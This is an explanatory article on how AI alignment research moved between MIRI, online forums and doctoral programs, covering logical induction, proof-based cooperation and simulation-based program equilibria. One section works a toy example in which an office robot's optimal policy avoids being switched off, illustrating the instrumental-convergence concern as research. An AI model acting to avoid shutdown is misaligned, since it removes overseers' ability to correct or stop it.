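# Researchers who carried alignment ideas between MIRI, online forums and doctoral programs

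## MIRI, the forums and the routes into doctoral research

AI alignment is the problem of building artificial intelligence systems that reliably act in people's interests, including systems more capable than people. Many ideas about alignment began outside universities, at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small California nonprofit, and on LessWrong, a discussion site with close ties to it. People there argued in ordinary prose that a capable machine might resist shutdown, gather resources it was not meant to have, or interfere with the signal that measures its success. Some of these arguments later became definitions and theorems in dissertations and peer-reviewed papers, often through people who had been part of both these communities and universities.

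### MIRI and its visitors

Eliezer Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins founded MIRI in July 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SIAI). According to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, its first official mission was to "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence", where "Friendly" meant benevolent and beneficial to humanity. The institute planned to build this AI itself, and only later turned to the dangers of advanced AI in general. Burden (2023), in *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, could not establish exactly when this change happened. The institute took its present name in January 2013, and that April its executive director, Luke Muehlhauser, announced a shift from public outreach towards mathematical research. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded a separate centre with overlapping concerns,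 the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), at Oxford in 2005, and it closed in 2024.

The institute found many of its early collaborators among LessWrong's readers. It began taking visiting fellows in June 2009, and that summer 15 LessWrong users shared a house in Santa Clara. *Be a Visiting Fellow at the Singularity Institute* (2010) offered stays of one week to three months, with flights, room and board but no other pay. Success in mathematics competitions, start-up experience or a talent for creating community counted in an applicant's favour, and applicants did not need a degree. One fellow, a software developer from Sweden, spent five weeks working on a conference website, a forecasting tool and some joint papers.

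The comments under the *Call for new SIAI Visiting Fellows* (2009) contain an early dispute about whether to write for academic readers at all. Yudkowsky had outlined timeless decision theory, an account of rational choice, on LessWrong, but he ranked putting its mathematics into publishable form below his planned book on rationality. Wei Dai, an independent researcher, answered that the outline gave him an intuitive grasp of the theory and several research ideas, but not enough detail to look for flaws. Dai thought a scientific publication should describe an idea in enough detail for readers to find any flaw in it.

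Research workshops brought MIRI closer to universities. The first, in November 2012, had four participants: Yudkowsky, two people from Google, and Paul Christiano of the University of California, Berkeley (MIRI, 2013). Thirteen people attended a workshop in December 2013, including mathematicians and students from Harvard, MIT and Princeton. MIRI's *Research Workshops* also lists six introductory meetings for researchers from different backgrounds, held between May and August 2015, and a series on machine learning from August 2016. In July 2018, MIRI's interns spent a weekend with interns from the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), which Stuart Russell leads at Berkeley.

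By then the workshops had a written program, Soares and Fallenstein's *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (2014). They called a smarter-than-human system "aligned" if it reliably pursues beneficial goals. The three challenges they saw were designing an agent that reliably pursues whatever goals it has, specifying goals that are beneficial, and making sure that the agent helps its programmers correct their mistakes. Most of the questions they thought tractable fell under reliable design: how an agent can model a world that contains it, how it should make decisions, how it should reason about mathematical statements when its deductive powers are limited, and how it can reason about an agent more intelligent than itself.

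Soares and Fallenstein wanted answers that gave a formal understanding, and they used chess to explain what they meant. In 1836, Edgar Allan Poe argued that a machine could not play chess because no move necessarily follows from the position on the board. In 1950, Claude Shannon described an ideal solution as a search through a tree of possible moves. Nobody can build the full tree, but after Shannon, programmers knew what ideal their shortcuts approximated and could explain why a given shortcut ought to work. MIRI hoped to reach a similar understanding of general intelligence.

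### Publishing on a forum

Yudkowsky started LessWrong in February 2009, seeding it with his own earlier blog posts. Within the year, the institute was describing the site as a key venue for recruitment. The site also became a place to publish research. MIRI's *7 new technical reports and a new paper* (2013) announced the results of the December workshop and referred readers to a forum post by Benya Fallenstein for context and discussion. In *MIRIxUW workshop*, the organizer of a reading group put another Fallenstein post first on the list of papers to read, noting that it was "actually a LW post rather than a paper".

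In 2015 MIRI opened a narrower site for technical work, the Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum. Its welcome post dates from March of that year, according to EA Forum's *AI Alignment Forum*. In October 2018 the LessWrong team replaced the site with the AI Alignment Forum and moved the old posts there. Habryka (2018), in *Announcing the new AI Alignment Forum*, explained that outsiders could take part through LessWrong, where every Alignment Forum post also appears and anyone can comment. Members can promote a good LessWrong post or comment to the Alignment Forum, and a person whose contributions they promote often becomes a candidate for membership. Each site keeps its own reputation scores.

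The AI Alignment Forum's membership stayed small, at 50 to 100 people according to its *Welcome & FAQ!* (2021). Members could post without review, while everyone else's submissions went into a queue for a decision within three days. In a survey of 34 early users, new theoretical research of the kind typical of MIRI or CHAI scored highest among eight types of content.

The forum's staff presented its ratings as a distributed form of peer review, faster than a journal's. The comparison is fair for speed and breadth of comment, but weaker for a long proof. A journal editor asks particular people to go through the argument, and the author has to answer them. Forum votes come from whoever reads the post, and a post can score highly for raising an interesting question even if nobody has checked its proposed answer.

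### What a doctorate adds

A doctoral student must satisfy a supervisor and a committee. The title page of Dennis's Berkeley dissertation, *On Problem Specification and Self-Referential Claims* (2023), names Russell as committee chair. Committee members need not share the student's worries about superintelligence, so the student has to state a problem that makes sense without those worries. Students usually do this by borrowing a formalism that the field already accepts. In *Principles of Metalevel Control*, also written under Russell, Hay studied how long an agent should think before it acts, and placed the question within two standard frameworks, one of them the Markov decision process. Conference and journal reviewers apply a similar test to each paper.

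Doctoral programs also give researchers more time, since students in computer science normally receive a stipend for several years. CHAI's *Our People* lists Dylan Hadfield-Menell's dates as 2013 to 2020 and Michael Dennis's as 2016 to 2023, whereas a visiting fellow in 2010 could stay for at most three months. Doctoral students have time to fail at a proof, change the definitions and try again, or to change subject. Rohin Shah began a Berkeley doctorate on program synthesis, the automatic writing of programs, and joined CHAI only in the fourth year.

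### Formalization in a small example

Formalization means restating an informal idea as a mathematical definition from which theorems can follow. For ideas about agents the most common starting point is the Markov decision process (MDP), a model of an agent that acts step by step. It has five parts:

- a set of states, the situations that can arise;
- a set of actions;
- transition probabilities $P(s' \mid s, a)$, the chance of arriving in state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$;
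- a reward function $R$, which gives each state (in some versions each action as well) a numerical score;
- a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less.

"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, and not on how the agent got there. A policy $\pi$ is a rule that says what the agent does in each state. Its value is the total discounted reward that the agent can expect from following it:

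$$V^{\pi}(s_0) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t R(s_t)\right]$$

An optimal policy is one with the highest value.

A hypothetical office robot starts at its dock. If it waits, a technician switches it off for good. If it leaves, it reaches the hall, then goes to either the kitchen or the library and stays there. The five states are dock, off, hall, kitchen and library. Every move succeeds, so each transition probability is 0 or 1. (If the dock's door stuck one time in ten, "leave" would lead to the hall with probability 0.9 and back to the dock with probability 0.1.) The reward is 1 for every step in the kitchen and 0 everywhere else, and $\gamma$ is 0.9.

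The policy "leave, then go to the kitchen" gets the robot there at step 2, so its value is $0.9^2 + 0.9^3 + \dots = 8.1$. The policy "wait" has value 0. The optimal policy therefore avoids the technician, although the reward function has no term for shutdown.

The informal claim that a robot with any goal will avoid shutdown is false. If the reward is 1 in the library and 0 elsewhere, leaving is again worth 8.1 and waiting is worth 0. But if the reward is 1 in the off state, waiting is worth $0.9 + 0.9^2 + \dots = 9$ and leaving is worth 0. The more careful claim is that a robot will avoid shutdown for most goals. Steve Omohundro argued that a wide range of goals would produce the same "drives", among them self-preservation, and Bostrom developed the point under the name "instrumental convergence", as Burden recounts. To prove the claim about most goals, a mathematician must first define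 "most" for infinitely many reward functions, and the theorem may depend on that definition.

The model also leaves a lot out. It treats the technician as a fixed transition, with no wishes for the robot to learn and no opinions for it to influence. The reward function is outside the office, so the robot cannot change it. The robot's computations are also separate from the world it acts on, and Soares and Fallenstein objected to this separation in older mathematical models of intelligence. Researchers concerned with any of these omissions have to extend the MDP or use a different model.

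### Four routes

Some people began a doctorate after working at or visiting MIRI. Ryan Carey's CV lists a medical degree, about a year as an assistant research fellow at MIRI, a post at FHI, and, from 2020, a doctorate in statistics at Oxford. Carey is now a research manager at MATS, an AI safety training program, according to MATS's *Ryan Carey*. Jan Leike attended a workshop in November 2013 while at the University of Freiburg, and another in June 2015 while at the Australian National University.

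Others went from a doctoral program to MIRI. MIRI's *Our Team* page describes Scott Garrabrant's doctorate as an application of theoretical computer science to enumerative combinatorics, the mathematics of counting. Andrew Critch finished a Berkeley doctorate in 2013 on algebraic geometry and its uses in machine learning, and his CV lists him at MIRI from 2015 to 2017. Their doctorates gave both of them mathematical training, but neither was about alignment. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen took leave from Berkeley's doctoral program in logic to join MIRI's staff in June 2017.

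Forum authors who wrote dissertations on alignment brought the subject to their doctoral programs. The clearest example is Alex Turner, who posted on LessWrong while he was a doctoral student at Oregon State University.

CHAI hired or hosted people who had first encountered the field elsewhere. Critch went there after MIRI. Turner was an intern there in 2018 and a research fellow in 2022. Michael Cohen arrived with an Oxford doctorate.

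These routes overlap, and some careers fit none of them. Hadfield-Menell, Dennis, Daniel Filan and Nick Hay were already at Berkeley when they attended the MIRI workshops in the table below. Hay later worked at the AI company Vicarious, according to The Org's *Nick Hay*.

| Name | Tie to MIRI, the forums or CHAI | Doctoral study | Later post | Records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ryan Carey | MIRI fellow, 2016–17 | Oxford, statistics, from 2020 | MATS | Carey; MATS |
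| Scott Garrabrant | MIRI workshop, May 2015 | UCLA, mathematics; there in May 2015 | MIRI | MIRI; MIRI |
| Abram Demski | MIRI workshop, July 2013 | University of Southern California, computer science; there by 2013 | MIRI | MIRI; MIRI |
| Tsvi Benson-Tilsen | MIRI workshop, November 2016 | Berkeley, logic; on leave | MIRI, from 2017 | MIRI; MIRI |
| Andrew Critch | MIRI workshop, July 2013 | Berkeley, mathematics, 2008–13 | MIRI, 2015–17; CHAI | Critch; CHAI |
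| Paul Christiano | MIRI workshop, November 2012 | Berkeley; there by 2012 | OpenAI; Alignment Research Center | MIRI; AI Alignment Forum |
| Alex Turner | Forum author; CHAI intern, July 2018 | Oregon State, computer science | CHAI, 2022–23; Google DeepMind | MIRI; CHAI |
| Lawrence Chan | CHAI intern, July 2018; forum author | Berkeley, under Anca Dragan and Russell | METR, which evaluates AI models | MIRI; CHAI |
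| Rohin Shah | Forum author; *Alignment Newsletter* | Berkeley, 2014–20 | Google DeepMind | CHAI; AI Alignment Forum |
| Dylan Hadfield-Menell | MIRI workshop, August 2016 | Berkeley, computer science, 2013–20 | MIT | MIRI; CHAI |
| Michael Dennis | MIRI workshop, March 2017 | Berkeley, computer science, 2016–23 | Google DeepMind | MIRI; CHAI |
| Daniel Filan | MIRI workshop, August 2016 | Berkeley, computer science; there by 2016 | MATS | MIRI; CHAI |
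| Nick Hay | MIRI workshop, June 2015 | Berkeley, under Russell; there by 2015 | Vicarious | MIRI; The Org |

### Evidence that a person carried an idea

CVs, staff pages and participant lists give the order of events, which is enough to rule out some explanations. For example, a workshop in August 2016 cannot be why Hadfield-Menell began a doctorate in 2013. These records don't show what anyone learned at a workshop, and their dates need some care. MIRI lists the same eight participants for April and July 2013, and the same ten for April and November 2017, probably because someone copied an entry by mistake.

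Acknowledgements in a dissertation or paper are more direct evidence of who influenced its content, because the author chose to credit those people. But authors thank people for an idea, for comments on a draft or simply for company, and often do not say which. A missing name also does little to show that someone had no influence.

Co-authorship is firmer evidence, since the authors share credit for the same definitions and proofs. MIRI notes that Benson-Tilsen collaborated on the paper "Logical Induction" before joining the staff full-time, so a Berkeley student worked on a MIRI project. A list of authors still does not show who supplied the idea and who supplied the proof, and supervisors in computer science are commonly co-authors on their students' papers.

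Forum drafts are the best evidence about the idea itself. Each post is dated, and a reader can compare its informal claim with the later definition to see what the author dropped, narrowed or added. The comments sometimes show who asked for the change. A draft cannot rule out that somebody else reached the same idea independently, or that the author got it from an unrecorded conversation.

The only evidence of researchers' motives comes from first-person accounts, which depend on memory and on who chooses to speak. Shah's entry on CHAI's page attributes the move there to a new conviction that building safe, aligned AI was important. Several former participants commented on the *Call for new SIAI Visiting Fellows* that their time with the institute had shaped their thinking, and one credited the summers of 2008 and 2009 with ideas still in use. But they were replying to a recruitment notice,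 and a fellow who had found the summer useless had little reason to comment. Such recollections deserve much more weight when a dated draft agrees with them.

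## Logical uncertainty, provable cooperation and decision theory

Soares and Fallenstein's research program included two questions close to mathematical logic. The first was how an agent should judge mathematical statements that it has no time to prove, and the second was how it should act when other agents can predict its choices. Mathematicians and logicians did most of MIRI's work on both. Scott Garrabrant attended a MIRI workshop in May 2015 as a doctoral student at UCLA. Sixteen months later, *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen et al., 2016) proposed the institute's best-known answer to the first question. Andrew Critch was another of the paper's five authors. The title page lists all five under MIRI, although Tsvi Benson-Tilsen had not yet left Berkeley's logic program to join the staff.

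Abram Demski had worked on the problem before attending a MIRI workshop in July 2013. Garrabrant and colleagues credit a 2012 paper by Demski with first formally stating one of their requirements. MIRI's undated staff page lists Demski as still completing a doctorate at the University of Southern California, with research on cognitive architectures. It gives no year for Garrabrant's degree. MIRI hired Sam Eisenstat, who had studied pure mathematics at Waterloo, and Marcello Herreshoff, both from Google.

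### Uncertainty about mathematics

Garrabrant and colleagues call doubt "logical uncertainty" when calculation alone can settle it. For example, someone may know that a program prints the 87,653rd digit of π but not have had time to work out the digit. If the output instead depended on a coin toss that nobody had seen, only observation could settle the doubt.

Standard probability theory cannot represent logical uncertainty. It requires that $\Pr(A) \le \Pr(B)$ whenever $A$ implies $B$. Let $\phi$ be the statement that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If $\phi$ is true, then it follows from $1+1=2$, as every mathematical truth does, so a perfect reasoner must be at least as sure of $\phi$ as of $1+1=2$. The theory therefore describes only reasoners who already know every logical truth. The statistician I. J. Good had recognized this difficulty by 1950. Mathematicians face it regularly. When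 Yitang Zhang proved a bound on the gaps between prime numbers, Garrabrant and colleagues were tempted to put more trust in the twin prime conjecture, which says that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2, but they could not use probability theory to work out how much more.

### The logical induction criterion

*Logical Induction* treats a reasoner's probabilities as prices. A share in a sentence pays \$1 if the sentence is true and nothing otherwise, so a reasoner who gives $\phi$ a probability of 50% will buy or sell shares in $\phi$ at 50 cents. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017), in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, a shorter version of the paper, build the definition from four parts:

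- a deductive process, which is a slow theorem prover that has produced a finite set $D_n$ of sentences by day $n$;
- a market, which is a computable sequence $\mathbb{P}_1, \mathbb{P}_2, \dots$ of price lists, one for each day;
- a trader, which is a rule that turns each day's prices into orders to buy and sell;
- exploitation, which happens when the possible values of a trader's holdings have no upper limit over time but do have a lower limit. The possible values on day $n$ are those that do not contradict $D_n$.

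A market is a logical inductor if no efficiently computable trader exploits it. A trader is efficiently computable if working out its orders for day $n$ takes time at most polynomial in $n$.

The digits of π illustrate the definition. Suppose the market keeps pricing "the $n$th digit of π is a 7" at 15 cents, for ever larger $n$. A trader sells one share, waits for the theorem prover to settle that digit, and then sells a share in a later one. About nine sales in ten earn 15 cents and the rest lose 85 cents, for an average gain of 5 cents per sale. Because the trader waits, it never has more than one unsettled share at risk, and its winnings grow without limit. A logical inductor therefore cannot keep this price. If no efficient method predicts the digits, the price must approach 10 cents.

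A similar argument proves that the price of every sentence converges. If a price kept swinging between 40 and 60 cents, for example, a trader could buy low and sell high forever. In the limit, the prices also form a consistent probability distribution, and they reach 0 only for sentences that the theory disproves and 1 only for sentences that it proves. Garrabrant and colleagues collected twelve properties that earlier writers had wanted from a good reasoner. They designed their criterion to meet two of these, computability and resistance to exploitation, and proved that the other ten follow. One of the ten is self-trust, which means that a logical inductor treats its later probabilities as more accurate than its present ones.

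The logical induction criterion relaxes an old argument for the laws of probability, which says that a reasoner who breaks them will accept a "Dutch book", a set of bets that together guarantee a loss. The original standard is too strict, because a bookmaker who knows one more theorem than the reasoner can always construct such a set. The new criterion considers only bookmakers limited to efficient computation, so a computer can satisfy it. Garrabrant and colleagues proved this with an algorithm that combines the possible bookmakers, called traders, into a single trading firm. Each trader has a budget, and the algorithm finds prices at which the firm can gain almost nothing.

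They also called the result "ultimately impractical". The algorithm wastes computing power, does not decide what to think about next, and has poor bounds on how fast it learns. Its guarantees concern only the long run, so they don't tell an engineer what a particular system will believe next week. Anyone could replace the first million days of prices with nonsense, and the market would still be a logical inductor. Critch and David Krueger made a related complaint in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) that the theory sets no upper limit on what a bounded reasoner can do and gives no usable estimate of how much computation a task will need.

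### Cooperation by proof

MIRI's work on agents that predict one another used the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets 2; if both defect, each gets 1; and if only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator 0. A player gains 1 by defecting whatever the other does, so standard game theory predicts that both will defect.

The prediction changes if the players submit computer programs that can read each other's source code. Game theorists had worked this out long before MIRI took it up. Van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge (2011), in *Program equilibrium*, trace the idea to J. V. Howard in 1988 and its fuller formal treatment to Moshe Tennenholtz in 2004. The early papers relied on a program that cooperates if the opponent's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. If both players submit it, neither can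 do better with a different program. But two such programs will defect against each other if their code differs by even one space.

In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) replaced the comparison of code with a search for a proof. Their program FairBot cooperates if it can prove, from the standard axioms of arithmetic, that its opponent will cooperate with it, and defects otherwise. If the axioms are sound, no opponent can defect against FairBot while FairBot cooperates. The outcome is harder to work out when FairBot meets another FairBot. Each program's cooperation seems to depend on the other's, so one would expect both searches to fail.

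Both succeed because of a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955. By Löb's theorem, a system that can prove $\Box P \to P$, where $\Box P$ means "$P$ has a proof", can also prove $P$. The system can therefore prove $\Box P \to P$ only for statements that it already proves, which is surprising because the implication is true for every statement if the system is sound. For example, if arithmetic could prove "if $1+1=3$ has a proof, then $1+1=3$", it would also prove that $1+1=3$.

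Let $A$ be the statement that one FairBot cooperates with the other, and $B$ the statement that the other cooperates in return. The argument takes five steps, all inside arithmetic:

1. By the definition of FairBot, $\Box B \to A$ and $\Box A \to B$.
2. Hence $(\Box A \land \Box B) \to (A \land B)$.
3. A proof of "$A$ and $B$" yields a proof of each, so $\Box(A \land B) \to (\Box A \land \Box B)$.
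4. Steps 2 and 3 together give $\Box(A \land B) \to (A \land B)$.
5. By Löb's theorem, arithmetic proves $A \land B$.

Each program can therefore find a proof that the other cooperates, and both cooperate. The argument does not require the two to share code, a programming language or even exactly the same axioms, but the outcome does depend on what they try to prove. Caspar Oesterheld has pointed out that the same logic applies to either action, so two programs that defect if they find a proof that the other defects, and cooperate otherwise, would both defect.

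FairBot also cooperates with a program that always cooperates, even though it could safely gain by defecting. Barasz and colleagues therefore designed PrudentBot, which also requires a proof that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects. This second proof uses stronger axioms, which include the consistency of arithmetic, because FairBot defects against a program that always defects only if arithmetic has no false proof that the program cooperates. PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot, and it defects against the program that always cooperates.

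Vladimir Slepnev, a LessWrong contributor, first proved the result for two FairBots, in an unpublished draft that Barasz and colleagues reproduce with his permission. They worked on their paper at a MIRI workshop in April 2013 and thanked LessWrong readers in it. It is less clear why anyone thought of using Löb's theorem. In episode 49 of the podcast AXRP, Daniel Filan (2026) guessed that people at MIRI were already thinking about the theorem as an obstacle to self-trust, since it limits how far an agent can rely on the proofs of a successor it builds. None of the paper's authors had confirmed this to him.

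### Proofs of limited length

A FairBot with unlimited time to search for proofs is a logical formula that nobody can run. Barasz and colleagues said that logicians already knew bounded versions of Löb's theorem well and that the paper's results would carry over to bounded agents. In *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, Critch (2016) treated the matter as open and supplied a proof. Critch writes in the acknowledgements that Paul Christiano's belief that such a result should exist strongly influenced the decision to look for one.

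Critch's FairBot$_k$ searches only for proofs of at most $k$ characters. Write $\Box_k P$ for "$P$ has a proof of at most $k$ characters", and let $p(k)$ be a statement about the number $k$. The theorem says that if the system proves

$$\forall k,\ \Box_{f(k)}\, p(k) \to p(k),$$

then for some threshold $\hat{k}$ it also proves $p(k)$ for every $k > \hat{k}$. The limit $f(k)$ has to grow fast enough, and in a proof system designed for easy checking anything that outgrows the logarithm of $k$ will do.

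The proof begins with a self-referential sentence $\psi(k)$ that is equivalent to "if $\psi(k)$ has a short proof, then $p(k)$". Given a short proof of $\psi(k)$, the system can also prove that this short proof exists, and can combine the two into a proof of $p(k)$ that stays within $f(k)$ characters. By the theorem's assumption, $p(k)$ then holds. So a short proof of $\psi(k)$ implies $p(k)$, which is what $\psi(k)$ states, and the system has proved $\psi(k)$ for all large $k$ at once. Applying that general proof to one particular $k$ adds only about as many characters as it takes to write $k$ down. For large $k$ the resulting proof of $\psi(k)$ is therefore short, and $p(k)$ follows.

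For two copies of FairBot$_k$, $p(k)$ is the statement that they cooperate. If either finds a proof of it within $k$ characters, both will cooperate, so the assumption holds with $f(k)=k$. FairBots with large enough limits therefore cooperate. Critch had asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what two FairBots would do, and all of them either guessed wrong or gave an invalid argument for the right answer. A further theorem covers pairs of different programs with different limits, provided each cooperates whenever it finds a proof that the other cooperates.

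This ensures that FairBot halts, but trying every string of up to $k$ characters quickly becomes impractical because the number of strings grows exponentially with $k$.

Critch also used FairBot to criticize causal decision theory, which tells an agent to judge an action by what it causes. If two FairBots in separate rooms will print their answers at the same moment, neither answer can affect the other, so a causal argument seems to recommend defection. Critch replied that it is logically impossible for one FairBot to defect while the other cooperates, so the argument compares cooperation with an outcome that can't happen. This objection applies only if the running program counts as the one making the choice. A causal decision theorist who chooses which program to submit can pick FairBot, because that choice affects what the opponent reads.

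### Caspar Oesterheld and cooperation by simulation

Oesterheld moved in the opposite direction, from informal work on decision theory into a doctoral program. *How to do conceptual research*, a LessWrong write-up of an interview, dates Oesterheld's decision to work on superhuman AI to late 2009 or early 2010, at age 15. A linear algebra course at the University of Hamburg began with the axioms of set theory, which led Oesterheld to automated theorem proving and then to AI. Yudkowsky's essays later turned that interest towards safety. Oesterheld worked at the Center on Long-Term Risk, formerly the Foundational Research Institute, and by 2017 was posting on LessWrong about Newcomb's problem, a puzzle in which someone has predicted the agent's choice. Underline's *Caspar Oesterheld* gives Duke University as the affiliation for a paper with the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer. By October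 2023, when Filan (2023) first interviewed Oesterheld, the two were at Carnegie Mellon as student and supervisor. Oesterheld has since finished the doctorate and joined Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, according to MATS's *Caspar Oesterheld*.

By the time Oesterheld began working on program equilibrium, MIRI was moving away from proofs. An undated forum post, *Prediction Based Robust Cooperation*, describes the change to agents that assign probabilities, such as logical inductors. These agents partly avoided the obstacle to self-trust but lost the mutual cooperation that Löb's theorem had provided. The post considers a substitute called NicerBot, which cooperates with a slightly higher probability than it expects from its opponent. NicerBot is not a best response to itself, since an opponent could cooperate slightly less often and still receive full cooperation.

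In *Robust program equilibrium*, Oesterheld (2018) proposed a program that cooperates with a small probability $\varepsilon$ without looking at its opponent. Otherwise it simulates what the opponent would do against it and copies the result. The program needs neither proofs nor predictions. In a footnote, Oesterheld credits Jessica Taylor, a co-author of *Logical Induction*, with a similar rule in a forum comment. Taylor's rule relied on a reflective oracle, an idealized device for predicting programs that may themselves consult it, whereas Oesterheld's program can run on an ordinary computer.

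When two copies meet, each may simulate the other, which simulates the first, and so on. Every level has a chance $\varepsilon$ of stopping the chain by cooperating outright, and the levels above then copy that cooperation. The chance of exactly $n$ nested simulations is $(1-\varepsilon)^n\varepsilon$, so the average number is

$$\sum_{n=0}^{\infty} n(1-\varepsilon)^n \varepsilon = \frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}.$$

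At $\varepsilon = 0.1$ this comes to nine simulations, and at $\varepsilon = 0.01$ to 99.

It is easy to check that neither player gains by switching to another program. Suppose the other program cooperates with probability $q$. Oesterheld's program then cooperates with probability $\varepsilon + (1-\varepsilon)q$. With the payoffs above, a player gets 1, plus 2 if the opponent cooperates, minus 1 for cooperating, so the other program's average payoff is

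$$1 + 2\big(\varepsilon + (1-\varepsilon)q\big) - q = 1 + 2\varepsilon + (1-2\varepsilon)q.$$

For any $\varepsilon$ below one half, the opponent's payoff rises with $q$ and peaks at 2 with full cooperation. At $\varepsilon=0.1$, a program that always defects gets only 1.2. Oesterheld's program gets 0.9 against it, compared with 1 under mutual defection. A smaller $\varepsilon$ reduces this loss but makes the simulations longer. Filan found the repetition wasteful, and Oesterheld answered that a clever compiler could detect the pattern and skip most of it.

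The program resembles tit for tat, the strategy for repeated games that cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's last move. Oesterheld proved more generally that a strategy for a repeated two-player game that responds only to the opponent's last move becomes a program for the one-shot game, and keeps properties such as how far an opponent can exploit it. Oesterheld's *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) shows that programs based on simulation are also compatible with programs based on proof. In the simplest case, the proof-based program cooperates if it can prove "if I cooperate, my opponent will". This is easy to prove against Oesterheld's program, which either cooperates anyway or copies its opponent.

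Like FairBot, Oesterheld's program cooperates with an unconditional cooperator. Filan objected that most things an agent meets, such as a water bottle, are not strategic at all, and an agent should not do them favours. Oesterheld thought the right response was less obvious, because an opponent's author might choose at random between an unconditional cooperator and a program that cooperates only with those who treat the unconditional cooperator well. A player who exploits the unconditional cooperator may then be failing a test inside a simulation. The weight this deserves depends on the likelihood of such a test, which is very unlikely for a water bottle and more plausible for a program written by a game theorist.

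In games with three or more players, the simulations may never end, because each program must simulate at least two others. At $\varepsilon=0.1$, every run starts at least 1.8 new runs on average. Emery Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer took up this problem in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024). If all the programs read the same sequence of random numbers, they can stop at the same point, and simulation then supports every outcome that Tennenholtz's code comparison does. With separate random numbers, it supports fewer outcomes, because a player can defect with a small, privately chosen probability and the others, whose simulations differ, will not reliably detect and punish it together. However, sharing a sequence requires some of the prior agreement that robust programs were meant to make unnecessary.

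### Learning to choose

Oesterheld's later work with Demski grew out of logical induction. It started with the question of how to build an agent that follows evidential decision theory, which judges an action by what it would be evidence for. According to *How to do conceptual research*, logical induction's use of a market led Oesterheld to the economic literature on prediction markets, and to a paper with Conitzer on rewarding experts who advise on decisions. Oesterheld then worked with Demski, under Conitzer's guidance, to apply the idea to MIRI's questions.

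The result was a theory of agents that face one decision after another, in Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*. In each round the agent picks an option, estimates its reward and then receives a reward between 0 and 1. It considers a set of hypotheses, each of which recommends an option and promises a reward. A boundedly rational inductive agent meets two conditions:

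- Its estimates do not exceed its actual rewards on average in the long run.
- If a hypothesis promises more than the agent's own estimate infinitely often, the agent must have grounds for turning it down. It has to test the hypothesis by following its advice, and the total shortfall of rewards below promises in those tests must grow without limit.

Oesterheld and colleagues use a paradox to show why such a theory is needed. An agent may take option $a_0$, which gives a reward of ½, or option $a_1$, which gives 1 if the agent's program chooses $a_0$ and 0 otherwise. An agent that knew every logical truth would know its own choice in advance. If it knew it would choose $a_0$, then $a_1$ would be worth 1 and it should choose $a_1$ instead; if it knew it would choose $a_1$, then $a_1$ would be worth 0 and it should choose $a_0$. Because either choice leads to a contradiction, no such agent can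 exist. An inductive agent that faces this choice repeatedly avoids the problem. One hypothesis always recommends $a_0$ and correctly predicts a reward of ½. The agent can therefore reject this hypothesis only finitely often, so its own reward estimates must eventually be at least ½. Its rewards must match those estimates on average, and $a_1$ gives nothing whenever the agent takes it, so the agent must learn to take $a_0$ almost every time.

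Unlike logical induction, the theory constrains an agent's choices as well as its beliefs. Like logical induction, it does so only in the long run. An agent learns to bet evenly on distant binary digits of π but need not do so at the start. Two such agents can converge to either mutual cooperation or mutual defection in the Prisoner's Dilemma, so cooperation is compatible with this kind of rationality, but the theory does not predict it.

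### Publication and criticism

Most of these results reached academic readers, in venues that differ a good deal.

| Result | Version discussed above | Academic venue |
|---|---|---|
| FairBot and PrudentBot | Barasz and colleagues, January 2014 | Workshop at AAAI, an AI conference, 2014 |
| Bounded Löb's theorem | Critch, February 2016 | *Journal of Symbolic Logic*, 2019 |
| Logical induction | Garrabrant and colleagues, September 2016 | TARK, a conference on rationality and knowledge, 2017 |
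| Cooperation by simulation | Oesterheld, 2018 | *Theory and Decision*, 2018 |
| Bounded inductive rationality | Oesterheld and colleagues, 2023 | TARK, 2023 |
| Simulation with more players | *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, December 2024 | AAAI, 2025 |

Relative to its importance to MIRI, logical induction has the weakest formal publication record. The conference version omits all the proofs for lack of space and refers readers to the 2016 technical report, whose appendices run past page 120. Critch's theorem appeared in a specialist journal under a longer title that mentioned both the generalization of Löb's theorem and the criterion for cooperation. Oesterheld's compatibility result remained an informal note.

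At the AAAI poster for the work on simulation, a game theorist told Oesterheld that it was strange for papers about robustness not to define it formally. Oesterheld agreed that the notion was intuitive. Robustness motivated the research, but nobody has yet formalized it. The papers prove that certain programs form an equilibrium, then argue informally that these programs are more robust than the program that compares code, which is fragile but also forms an equilibrium. A definition would have to settle which changes to an opponent's program are harmless and whether, for instance, an opponent who cooperates 95% of the time deserves punishment.

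In *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer objected to relying on proofs because it may be impossible to prove anything about the output of an opponent that is a large neural network. The forum post *A failed solution to open-source game theory* also described proofs about arbitrary programs as too hard, and warned that simulations might run for a long time. Filan replied that proof is a stand-in for well-founded beliefs about another agent, and that something like Löb's theorem may hold for those beliefs too. MIRI's experience gives some reason for doubt, since its researchers lost this form of cooperation when they replaced proofs with probabilities.

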